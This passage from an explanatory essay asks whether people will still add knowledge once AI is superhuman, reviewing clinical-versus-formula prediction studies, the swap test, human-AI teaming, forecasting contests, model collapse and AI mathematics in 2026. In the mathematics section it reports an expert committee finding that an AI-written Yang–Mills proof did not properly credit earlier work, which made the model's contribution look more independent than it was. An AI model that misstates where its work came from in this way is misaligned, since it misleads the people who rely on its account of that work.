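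How likely this is depends on whether human culture, like rule 54, has a short program behind it that enough compute would reveal. Finzi and colleagues think such collapses are uncommon. They accept that the laws of physics might in principle be a short program for all natural data, but expect that running it would take more compute than any physical observer could have. An ASI would more plausibly exhaust human ideas by learning their structure from the enormous existing record. Even then, it would exhaust only the ideas in that record and others like them.

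Epiplexity isn't a measure of usefulness either. Finzi and colleagues stress that a model can learn a lot of structure that is irrelevant to the task. In one test, they trained models on chess games with the final position written either after the moves or before them. Putting the position first made the games harder to predict but gave them more epiplexity. After further training, the models that had seen the position first were much better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles.

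By contrast, the answer about the two boxes has almost no epiplexity. It is one unpredictable bit, with no pattern that the machine could reuse, but it is worth $500. Many of the names and dates in the other 97% of the information in text are also valuable despite containing no reusable pattern. An ASI that had learned everything it could from human ideas might still need to ask a person for a fact.

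### Heat

According to the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy (physical disorder) of an isolated system can't fall. Living things stay orderly by passing entropy to their surroundings, mostly as heat, so people do add entropy to the world in this physical sense. Someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day gives off about 100 watts of heat on average.

The second law of thermodynamics applies to computers as well as to humans. An H100 chip gives off about 700 watts of heat at full load, as much as seven people, and a data centre that draws 100 megawatts gives off as much as a million people.

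The physical and informational senses of entropy are connected. Erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. But this limit applies to brains and chips alike, and the minimum for erasing all thousand coin flips is less than a billionth of a billionth of the heat a person gives off in a second.

The remaining question is how efficient a person is compared with an H100, and the answer depends on which energy we count. The table gives a person's operations per joule as a multiple of an H100's, based on Restrepo's low and high estimates of the brain's computing power.

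| Energy counted for the person | Power | Low brain estimate | High brain estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain only | 20 W | 17.5 times the chip | 17,500 times |
| Whole body | 100 W | 3.5 times | 3,500 times |
| Average energy use per person worldwide | About 2,400 W | 0.15 times | 150 times |

The brain alone is very energy-efficient, but people also heat their homes, travel and buy things that take energy to make. Counting all of this could make a person less efficient than the chip, although the comparison leaves out the energy that chips need for cooling, networks and manufacture.

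Operations per joule are a poor measure of what those operations achieve. Someone who takes ten seconds to multiply two two-digit numbers uses about 1,000 joules, while an H100 chip can do the same multiplication for less than a trillionth of a joule. But a person might see at a glance what is wrong with a broken machine when an AI system would need hours of computing to work it out. During a job that takes a person eight hours, the body uses about 0.8 kilowatt-hours. A single H100 uses that much energy in a little over an hour, so an AI system running on one would be more efficient if it finished the job sooner than that.

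Machines may eventually use less energy than people for every task. People would then be inefficient, but they would still produce more than heat, just as an old filament bulb still produces light even though an LED gives the same light for less power. Most of the energy in the eight-hour example keeps the person alive, and they would need it whether they worked or not. Thinking hard uses little more energy than resting, so if people are going to be alive anyway, asking one of them a question takes almost no extra energy.

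## Testing whether a person knows something the machine does not

Asking people questions may use almost no extra energy, but under premise 3 their answers would be either predictable to an ASI or noise. Nobody can test this on an ASI yet, but since the 1950s researchers have compared people's predictions with those of simpler algorithms on the same cases, such as patients, students and companies. People often predict less accurately than the algorithm but still have information that it lacks.

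### Meehl, Goldberg and Dawes

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared clinicians with formulas at predicting how people would turn out. The clinicians read someone's file and formed a judgement, while the formulas combined the numbers in the file, such as test scores. The formulas did better. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes still could not find a study in which clinicians had beaten a formula that used the same information.

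One example came from the University of Oregon, where the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared ways of predicting how the faculty would later rate graduate students. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ones, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Simply adding up each student's exam score, earlier grades and the selectivity of their college, with equal weights, gave a correlation of 0.48. (The committee's figure rests on only 23 of the 111 students, because its rating scale kept changing.)

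In a study Lewis Goldberg published in 1970, 29 clinical psychologists judged from personality tests whether each of 861 patients was neurotic or psychotic. Goldberg then built a formula to imitate each psychologist, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. For 26 of the 29, the formula predicted the diagnosis better than the psychologist did. The usual explanation is that a psychologist's judgments vary for irrelevant reasons, such as the case they saw just before, and the formula keeps their general policy without that variation.

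Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan then tried formulas with random weights. They fixed only the direction of each variable, so that higher grades always counted in a student's favour. The table shows the average correlation between prediction and outcome.

| What they predicted | Human judges | Formulas imitating the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
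| Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Random weights did about as well as the experts' own, so the imitations' success can't have come from the experts' skill at weighing the evidence. The imitations only had to use the same weights every time and get the direction of each variable's effect right.

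Dawes knew of one published exception, in which 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time, and their imitations were right 72% of the time. Goldberg rescaled some lopsided financial ratios, reanalysed the data, and found that 72% of the imitations beat the officers they imitated.

People still had to choose the variables. Dawes thought that experts are good at knowing what to look for and bad at combining what they find. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors recorded features of each biopsy and then rated how severe the disease was. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features they had recorded did, so the doctors had noticed useful information that their ratings failed to capture.

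### The broken leg

In these comparisons, people and formulas had the same information. Meehl also considered a case where the person knows one more fact. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore that prediction. Even an excellent formula would leave out broken legs because they are so rare.

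It is hard to know when to make an exception. Imagine that the formula is right on 900 evenings out of 1,000, and that ten of its mistakes are due to broken legs. A friend who overrules it on those ten evenings, and on no others, will be right 910 times. But suppose the friend also overrules it on 50 other evenings because of worthless hunches. The formula would have been right on about 45 of them, so the friend's total falls to about 870, which is worse than the formula's 900 even though the friend knows about the broken legs and the formula doesn't.

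People find it hard to forgive a formula's mistakes. Dawes recalls that a veterans' hospital stopped using Goldberg's formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, although no one had ever found a clinician who did better.

### Swapping the experts' decisions

A person's accuracy does not always show what they know, so *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a direct test for that knowledge.

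A simplified version of their opening example shows why this is possible. Suppose an outcome is the sum of two numbers. The first is 8 and is in the records. The second is either +1 or −1, and only the expert can see that it is +1 this time. An algorithm with access to the records predicts 8, which is close to the true answer of 9. The expert reasons crudely, adding a point for each positive number and subtracting one for each negative number, and predicts 2, which is far off. But anyone with the records can see that the first number accounts for one of the expert's two points, so the other must come from the second number. Combining the two predictions gives exactly 9.

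Let X be the algorithm's inputs, Y the outcome and Ŷ the expert's prediction. The expert adds nothing if

Y is independent of Ŷ, given X

In other words, someone who has the inputs should not change their estimate of the outcome after hearing the expert's opinion. This is the first part of the only-entropy claim applied to a single question, with the algorithm's inputs standing in for everything an ASI knows.

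To test it on doctors who decide whether to admit patients to hospital, researchers would:

1. Pair up patients who have the same inputs, so that the algorithm cannot tell them apart.
2. Count how many of the doctors' decisions turned out to be wrong.
3. Toss a coin for each pair and, if it lands heads, swap the two patients' decisions. Then count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, starting from the real decisions each time.
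5. Find the fraction of these shuffled sets that contain fewer errors than the real decisions, settling ties at random.

If the doctors used only the algorithm's inputs, which of two identical-looking patients they sent home would be a matter of luck. Swapping the two decisions would then be as likely to remove errors as to add them. If almost every shuffled set is worse than the real one, the doctors must have been able to tell some of these patients apart.

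Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or gut. Doctors can assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts, including pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. The study's definition of a bad outcome included needing urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, dying within 30 days, or returning to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. Admitting a patient counted as correct if the patient had a bad outcome or would have had one if sent home. About 42% of patients had a bad outcome.

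| Who gets admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Bad outcomes caught | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

A hospital looking only at this table might use the score alone to decide whom to admit. With a threshold of 2, it would catch nearly as many serious cases and admit far fewer people who could have gone home.

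The swaps gave a different result. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, 956 swaps didn't change the number of errors, usually because the doctors had treated both patients alike or both had the same outcome. Of the other 44 swaps, 42 made the decisions worse and two made them better. If swaps were equally likely to help or hurt, the chance of at least 42 out of 44 making the decisions worse would be less than one in ten billion.

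The doctors' decisions may have affected the outcomes as well as predicted them, because some of the treatments that counted as bad outcomes are given only in hospital. A specialist rather than the emergency doctor usually decided whether to give those treatments, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

If the doctors did know more, some of it was probably mundane. Blood thinners make bleeding more dangerous, but the score leaves them out, and a patient's medical record may not mention them. A doctor can ask the patient. No algorithm, not even an ASI, could work out from the score's nine inputs alone whether a patient takes them. But an ASI wouldn't be limited to those inputs, and it could read the whole record and question the patient itself. The doctor might then have nothing to add, though the patient would still know things the ASI had to ask about.

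### College advisers

University advisers' knowledge is harder to isolate than that of doctors deciding whether to admit a patient, because the advisers are trying to change an outcome rather than predict it. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, adapted the swap test to a randomised trial at Georgia State University, where software flagged students at risk of failing. Five specially trained advisers worked with 520 students, while 517 others had ordinary advisers.

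The programme raised average grades by 0.16 points after four years and the graduation rate by 7% after six. Georgia State was the only one of eleven institutions in the wider trial where the benefit was significant. Both groups had human advisers, so this comparison cannot separate the advisers' effect from the software's.

Schechtman and colleagues looked for the advisers' knowledge in records of 3,507 meetings with 424 students. They paired students with similar backgrounds in the same semester, then swapped each pair's records of whether an adviser had taken a particular action, such as recommending a timetable. Five of the 20 kinds of action were related to students' grades or to whether they stayed enrolled, in ways that their backgrounds did not explain. Those five kinds made up 67% of the advisers' actions, and the researchers estimate that this share was potentially based on expert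 knowledge.

The word "potentially" matters because Schechtman and colleagues prove that data of this kind can never show on their own whether an adviser picked the right students for an action. The action might have changed the outcome equally for everyone. Students who intend to stay are probably more likely to ask for help with next semester's timetable. Three of the five actions were associated with lower grades, which could mean that the advisers had spotted students in trouble or that they gave bad advice.

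The pairing also used only data the university had when students enrolled. A better algorithm could have used last semester's grades, which might explain why an adviser had raised concerns about a student's progress.

The advisers' notes are more convincing than the 67% figure. The advisers wrote about money problems, career plans and personal circumstances that the software had no access to. In one case, which closely resembles the broken-leg example, a student explained that a medical condition made it hard to walk far, so the adviser found classes in nearby buildings. The student later got high grades.

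### Human and AI teams

Knowing something useful does not guarantee that a person will improve an AI's decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, each of which measured how well people did alone, an AI did alone and the two did together. It expressed the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation.

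| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Team against the human alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of human or AI | −0.23 |
| – when choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| – when creating something | +0.19 |
| – when the human alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| – when the AI alone beat the human | −0.54 |

People did better with an AI's help than without it, but on average the stronger of the two did better still working alone. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) gives diagnosing patients and spotting deepfakes as examples of decision tasks, and answering questions in a chat as an example of a creative task. The result for creative tasks comes from only 34 measurements and could be due to chance, although the difference between creative and decision tasks was statistically significant.

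One group of experiments used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%, so the people working with the AI would have done better to accept all its answers. In identifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the two together 90%. To reach 90%, the bird watchers must have been right about many pictures that the AI got wrong, and followed the AI on many that they would have got wrong alone.

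Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, the arrangement will look worse as AI improves, because more tasks will move into the last row of the table. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, and AI in late 2026 is far more capable.

But a negative g is weak evidence for premise 3. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, so the result depends on how well people use advice. The friend with 50 worthless hunches would also have produced a negative g. An algorithm that weighted the person's opinion could ignore the hunches and still use the broken-leg cases. Only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task.

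### Whether people had a chance to learn

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and argued that most of them had neglected human learning, and so underestimated how well people and AI can work together. In a typical experiment, people judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and never found out which answers were right, so they had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Only ten of the papers included conditions in which people learned the right answer afterwards.

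| Condition | Hedges' g against the better of human or AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Explanations seem to help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right. That is plausible, since people may otherwise be persuaded by a confident explanation of a wrong answer. But the last row is based on 24 results, and both intervals for feedback include zero. None of the experiments randomly assigned who got feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the pattern.

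Learning could also raise the score, g, without people contributing anything. Berger and colleagues analyzed individual answers from three of the studies and found that people learned to side with an AI that was better than them if they had clues about when it was right. Someone who learned to agree with it every time would bring g up to zero. Only a score above zero shows that the person added something, and the evidence for that in these experiments is tentative.

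### Forecasting contests

Forecasting has changed faster than any of this research. Metaculus, a website where people predict public events, runs a regular Cup open to people and bots. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a bot that Metaculus ran on the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring contest. Specialised bots did much better. By 20 August, one called laertes was leading the summer Cup and AI held five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. When the Cup ended in September, AI systems took the top two places, the first time an AI had won, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

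In a separate contest, Metaculus pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their lead in the summer was 0.26, which is easily small enough to be luck. Scored individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion about superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting events.

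Human forecasts can still be useful when they only tie with the bots' forecasts. Metaculus scores forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, which rewards averaging. Suppose two events both occur. The professionals gave them probabilities of 80% and 40%, and the bots gave them 40% and 80%. Each team gets the same total score as if it had said 57% both times. Averaging their forecasts gives 60% both times, which scores better than either team.

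The average of two forecasts always scores at least as high as the average of their scores, and higher if the forecasts differ. The professionals were 0.26 points ahead of the bots in the summer, so averaging their forecasts with the bots' would have beaten the bots by at least 0.13 points per question. Berger and colleagues also say the benefit of statistically combining independent human and AI judgements is well documented.

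But another team of bots might have helped just as much. People's forecasts would show that they know something machines don't only if they improved the mixture more than additional machine forecasts do. Adding more bots indiscriminately doesn't work, since a team of all 274 bots in Wilson's summer contest trailed the professionals by 12 points. A fair comparison would need a second team of bots that was as good as the top ten and whose mistakes resembled the top ten's no more than the professionals' mistakes did.

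How much a weaker forecaster can add depends on whether they make the same mistakes as the stronger one. Suppose both predict a quantity such as next month's inflation, neither is biased, and the person's typical error is twice the machine's. If r is the correlation between their errors, the best weight to give the person's forecast is

(1 − 2r) / (5 − 4r)

At r = 0.5, the best weight for the person's forecast is zero, because the forecast is equivalent to the machine's with extra noise, as premise 3 claims. At r = 0.3, the best weight is about 10%, which lowers the average squared error by about 4%. If the person's errors were ten times the machine's and unrelated to them, the best weight and the improvement would both be only about 1%. People could therefore keep adding information long after it had stopped being worth collecting.

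The best human and AI forecasters can both be compared with prediction markets, whose prices pool the bets of many traders. ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price for some questions. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had reliably beaten that price. The two that came closest were an AI system and the median superforecaster. Either might still have had information that the price lacked, just as the emergency doctors had information that the score lacked even though the score was more accurate. But if they did, they did not use it well enough to reliably do better than they would have by copying the price.

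### Chess teams

In chess, both players can see the whole board, so a person has no facts about the position that the machine lacks and can add only judgement. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, promoted a form of the game in 1998 in which each player could consult a computer. In an online tournament of this kind in 2005, two American amateurs with three computers beat teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov attributed their win to their skill at directing the computers' analysis.

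Dawes wrote in 1979 that chess grandmasters consider no more moves than weaker experts do, but know which ones to look at. In 2005 people could still help a computer by choosing which moves to examine. Chess programs have since become so strong that a person who overrules one is much more likely to make a mistake than to correct one. At the highest level, correspondence players, who are allowed to use programs and can spend days on a move, now draw nearly all their games. This suggests that the human adds very little, though most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, which would also make draws common.

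### Running the test on an ASI

The swap test cannot match cases on everything an ASI knows, because no two cases would be the same. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method works poorly even with a large number of ordinary inputs. But they point out that researchers can match cases on the algorithm's prediction instead of its inputs. Researchers could pair events to which the ASI had given the same probability, then swap the human forecasts between the two events in each pair. If swapping consistently made the human forecasts less accurate, those forecasts would contain information missing from the ASI's predictions.

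Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because valuable knowledge can be rare. Suppose people knew something decisive about one pair in every thousand. Even if swapping each of those pairs made their forecasts worse, ruling out luck at the usual 5% level would take five such pairs, and so about 5,000 pairs in total. The emergency departments' 3,617 patients made 1,808 pairs, which would be expected to include only about two such pairs.

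## Whether machine knowledge still needs human knowledge

Even if people seldom know anything decisive that a machine doesn't, machines learned most of what they know from human writing. This does not refute premise 1, that machines will produce nearly all *new* knowledge, because a machine could have learned everything it knows from existing human writing and still learn nothing from what people write next.

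### The stock and the next contribution

Adam Smith observed in 1776 that water is far more useful than diamonds but buys far less. Later economists explained this by separating the value of all the water from the value of one more litre. People would die without water, but a household with a running tap gains almost nothing from another litre, and the price reflects that small gain.

Knowledge can work the same way. Suppose an AI model scores 5% on a chemistry exam before reading any chemistry books and 90% after reading all 10,000 of them. Together the books add 85 percentage points. One more book, even if it is as good as the others, might raise the score only to 90.01%. Someone who argues that AI will always need people because it learned from them is confusing the value of all the books together with the value of the next one.

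The old books could lose their importance too, if machines found another way to learn chemistry.

### Learning without human examples

In board games, machines did find another way. AlphaGo, the program from the company DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had started by imitating human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero (2017), started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself:

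1. A neural network looks at a position and estimates which moves are promising and who will win. At first it is guessing.
2. The program uses these estimates to search through possible continuations. The move it settles on is usually better than the network's first guess.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine who won.
4. Training adjusts the network towards the moves that the search chose and towards the actual result, and the program plays again.

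After three days, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught network became the stronger player within a day.

AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. It played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, a leading program that relied on human programmers' ideas about what makes a position good. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

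In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a language model, R1-Zero, that had learned to reason by a similar method. The model wrote several solutions to each mathematics problem, a program compared their final answers with the correct one, and training made the successful reasoning more likely. This stage of training included no worked solutions. The model's score on a competition for strong American high-school students rose from 15.6% to 71%. Unlike AlphaZero, it had already been trained on an enormous amount of human text, so it still needed existing human knowledge, even though it didn't need a new human example for each thing it learned.

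Learning from rewards in this way is called reinforcement learning. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, this method has driven AI's gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is less well defined.

The method needs a reliable test of success that is practical to run many times. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts. After 100,000 attempts, it has about 100 correct solutions to learn from, if the test can identify them. But if the test also accepts 1% of the failures, the model learns from 999 wrong solutions as well, and about 91% of its training examples are wrong. Some tests, such as five-year clinical trials, are impossible to run 100,000 times.

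### Model collapse

Without such a test, a model that learns from its own output can get steadily worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described this process, model collapse, in *Nature*, in 2024. It happens in stages:

1. A model learns from human text, which mentions rare things only a few times.
2. The model writes the training text for its successor, and by chance leaves some of the rare things out.
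3. The successor can't recover them, because nothing in its training text mentions them.
4. Each generation adds errors of its own, until the output is narrow and repetitive and bears little relation to the original.

For example, suppose a dialect word appears once in a text of 1,000 words. A model learns every word's frequency perfectly from that text, then writes another 1,000 words. The chance that the dialect word does not appear in the new text is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. If each later model learns only from the previous one's text, a word that disappears cannot return, so the chance that it is gone rises to 73% after five generations and 84% after ten.

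In one of Shumailov's experiments, a small language model was trained on Wikipedia articles, and each successor was trained on the previous model's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept 10% of the original text in every generation's training data, the models got only slightly worse.

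Keeping all the original data works better still. *Technohybridism* (2026) cites a finding by Gerstgrasser and colleagues that models can avoid collapse if machine-made data accumulate alongside the real data instead of replacing them. The difference between accumulating and replacing data can be calculated exactly for linear regression, a simple method of fitting a line to data. The table sets the first model's average squared error at 1.

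| Generation | Error if new data replace old | Error if data accumulate, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

If the data accumulate, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the total, so its random errors count a tenth as much. They add only a hundredth as much to the squared error as the first batch's did. However many generations follow, the total squared error never exceeds 1.65 times the first batch's contribution.

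Filtering can also help. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues showed in 2024 that even an imperfect checker could prevent collapse in a mathematical task and a news summarisation task. But a filter only removes bad output, so a proof checker cannot supply a kind of proof that the model has stopped attempting.

### How much human data is enough

*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that adding small, fixed proportions of real data does not stop model collapse, and calculates that models need more human data than earlier work implied. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes recovery from collapse as nearly impossible.

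How a developer trains each generation also matters. *SIGMA* (2026) compared models that restarted from the same original version in every generation with models that built on the previous one. Both learned from a mixture of real and machine-made text. In the models that built on their predecessors, whole categories of output began to disappear around the twentieth generation.

These findings are less reassuring for human contributors than they look. The "real" data that prevented collapse in the experiments by Shumailov and Gerstgrasser were old data, which developers can keep. Models need new human text to follow changes in human language and life, but a weather model can get new data from satellites. *Preventing Model Collapse* also assumes that the aim is to keep matching a distribution of human text, whereas AlphaGo Zero became stronger than people at Go partly by departing from human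 play.

Laboratories also know about the danger and do not train models only on unfiltered model output. *Dream machine* (2026), on the future of creative work, treats the size of the effect in practice as an open question. OpenAI's models kept getting better at predicting unseen code during 2026, although machines had written much of the web by then.

### Mathematics in 2026

Premise 1 came closest to being true in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, in a wave of work by AI and by people who relied heavily on it. That was more than in 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. Counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade,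 so machines were doing more than finding exceptions to other people's conjectures.

The largest batch came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, including them makes the cost per result about eleven times as high. The upper estimate would then be about $11,000, which would pay a mathematician for only a month or two.

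Many of the papers came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Leech and colleagues report that 42% had a complete Lean proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the language, reports that about 45% had at least some Lean code. For around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code proved only a lesser result from the paper or did not state the main theorem.

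On 20 November the Riemann hypothesis was proved too, by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, using the company's internal models. The hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spaced.

djbinder compares the shock to what Go players felt after AlphaGo, but points out an important difference. Go is a contest between people, so players can carry on competing however strong the machines become. Mathematics is cumulative, and a theorem stays proved. A mathematician who spends five years on a problem that a machine solves in the fourth has lost the chance to be the first to solve it.

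### What people had supplied

The machines' results still contained a great deal of human work. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favourite trick was to replace a geometric space with a different kind of object from another branch of mathematics. He used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert extended that work in another paper. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer reports finding the trick and both papers in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. He called the solutions deeply creative.

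One of OpenAI's most admired October results, a step towards the Riemann hypothesis, had a similar origin. According to its paper, the contribution was to make two existing methods compatible.

Machine-written proofs do not always credit the earlier work they rely on. OpenAI also gave a committee of five outside experts its proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, the committee (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) accepted the proof but found that the earlier work it rests on "is not properly credited", so the references made the model's work look more independent than it was.

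A machine that uses a human theorem might still have managed without it. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard opening sequences that Go players had worked out over centuries, then abandoned some for others. To find out whether OpenAI's model needed Sauer's trick, researchers would have to train it without the relevant papers and see whether it still solved the two problems. If it did, but took 100 times as long, the human work would have saved computing time but would not have been necessary.

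People had also chosen the problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute put the Riemann hypothesis on its list of Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, according to its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). The mathematician Thomas Bloom compiled hundreds of Paul Erdős's questions on a website. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Erdős sometimes stated a problem ambiguously, so Bloom had to work out its most sensible version. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the site changed from "open" to "solved", though some of them had been solved years before.

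Stating a problem correctly for a computer is harder than it sounds. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Xena gives a two-line version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mathematician who knows Lean would notice the mistake. But a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium problem, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond the standard library.

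The same problem arose with Yang–Mills. A computer could confirm that OpenAI's formal proof was valid, but not that it proved what OpenAI had announced. The theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory it described was Yang–Mills theory. Douglas and colleagues wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed.

The tests were a new human contribution, unlike Sauer's trick, which was already in print. So even in mathematics the next human contribution was worth something in November 2026, though that may change. When the company Axiom produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the statement relied on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. The Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest definitions. The best evidence that the definitions were right was that the machine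 had proved the theorem with them.

That worries some of the people who know Lean best. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome using AI to translate mathematics into a form computers can check, but warn that rushing would probably do lasting damage.

The Association for Human Mathematics objected to the results themselves, complaining that mathematicians had not asked for the work. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) mocked this by imagining G. H. Hardy making the same complaint to Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian mathematician who sent him pages of strange new identities. Aaronson expects that people who understood the ideas in OpenAI's papers could use them to do many new things, some of them practical. He adds that this is a reason to keep human understanding central, but only for people who don't want to leave the understanding to AI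 too.

### Judging which research is worth doing

Choosing a good problem is the part of research that can't be tested easily. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton of Anthropic tried to measure this skill by showing AI models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which was better. The best model agreed with the experts' verdicts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. Sarah Wang reported in November that two newer models had scored near 50% and a third had scored below 50%.

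With 92 pairs, luck could move a score by ten points in either direction, so the test can't show that the newer models were worse. But it suggests that they weren't much better, even though AI solved problems in those months that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. People with relevant knowledge disagreed with the experts' verdicts in almost a quarter of cases, so part of what the models lack may be agreement with a particular group's opinions.

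*IdeaTaste* (2026) has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Six models read the research literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the benchmark compared with what researchers in four fields published in 2026. The models reached 26% of the human level at matching the papers that researchers cited, and 18% at matching their ideas. They found the topics and methods that researchers were working on but rarely proposed the same concrete plans. That could be because the models' plans were worse, but a model with much better ideas than the researchers would also score badly.

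Direct judgements of quality avoid this problem, and also favoured people. METR, which evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, and that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their own evaluation, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by agents running on leading models.

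Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, replies that AI can be worse at a task without improving at it slowly. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, though research taste may be among the slower ones to improve. What models learn from checkable tasks also carries over to other tasks, and developers can still use tests that take longer to run for training.

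Both sides could be right about the gap. If AI's ability doubled every four months on checkable tasks and every year on open-ended ones, the ratio between the two would quadruple every year, but AI would still eventually overtake people at open-ended work. A widening gap is good evidence that people had something to add in 2026, but much weaker evidence that they always will. The TASTE scores are a bigger problem for Todd because they showed no clear improvement.

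Growth in the number of papers does not settle the question either. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that submissions of new mathematics papers doubled in some areas in under a year, but that the value of AI's contribution is hard to measure. Its software security figures show why volume can mislead, since the number of known vulnerabilities grew much faster than the number that attackers were known to have exploited.

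### What developers pay experts

AI developers pay for new human knowledge, so it still has value to them. In October 2025, the recruitment company Mercor said it was paying more than $1.5 million a day to doctors, lawyers and other contractors who wrote and graded tasks for AI models. The contractors earned over $85 an hour on average.

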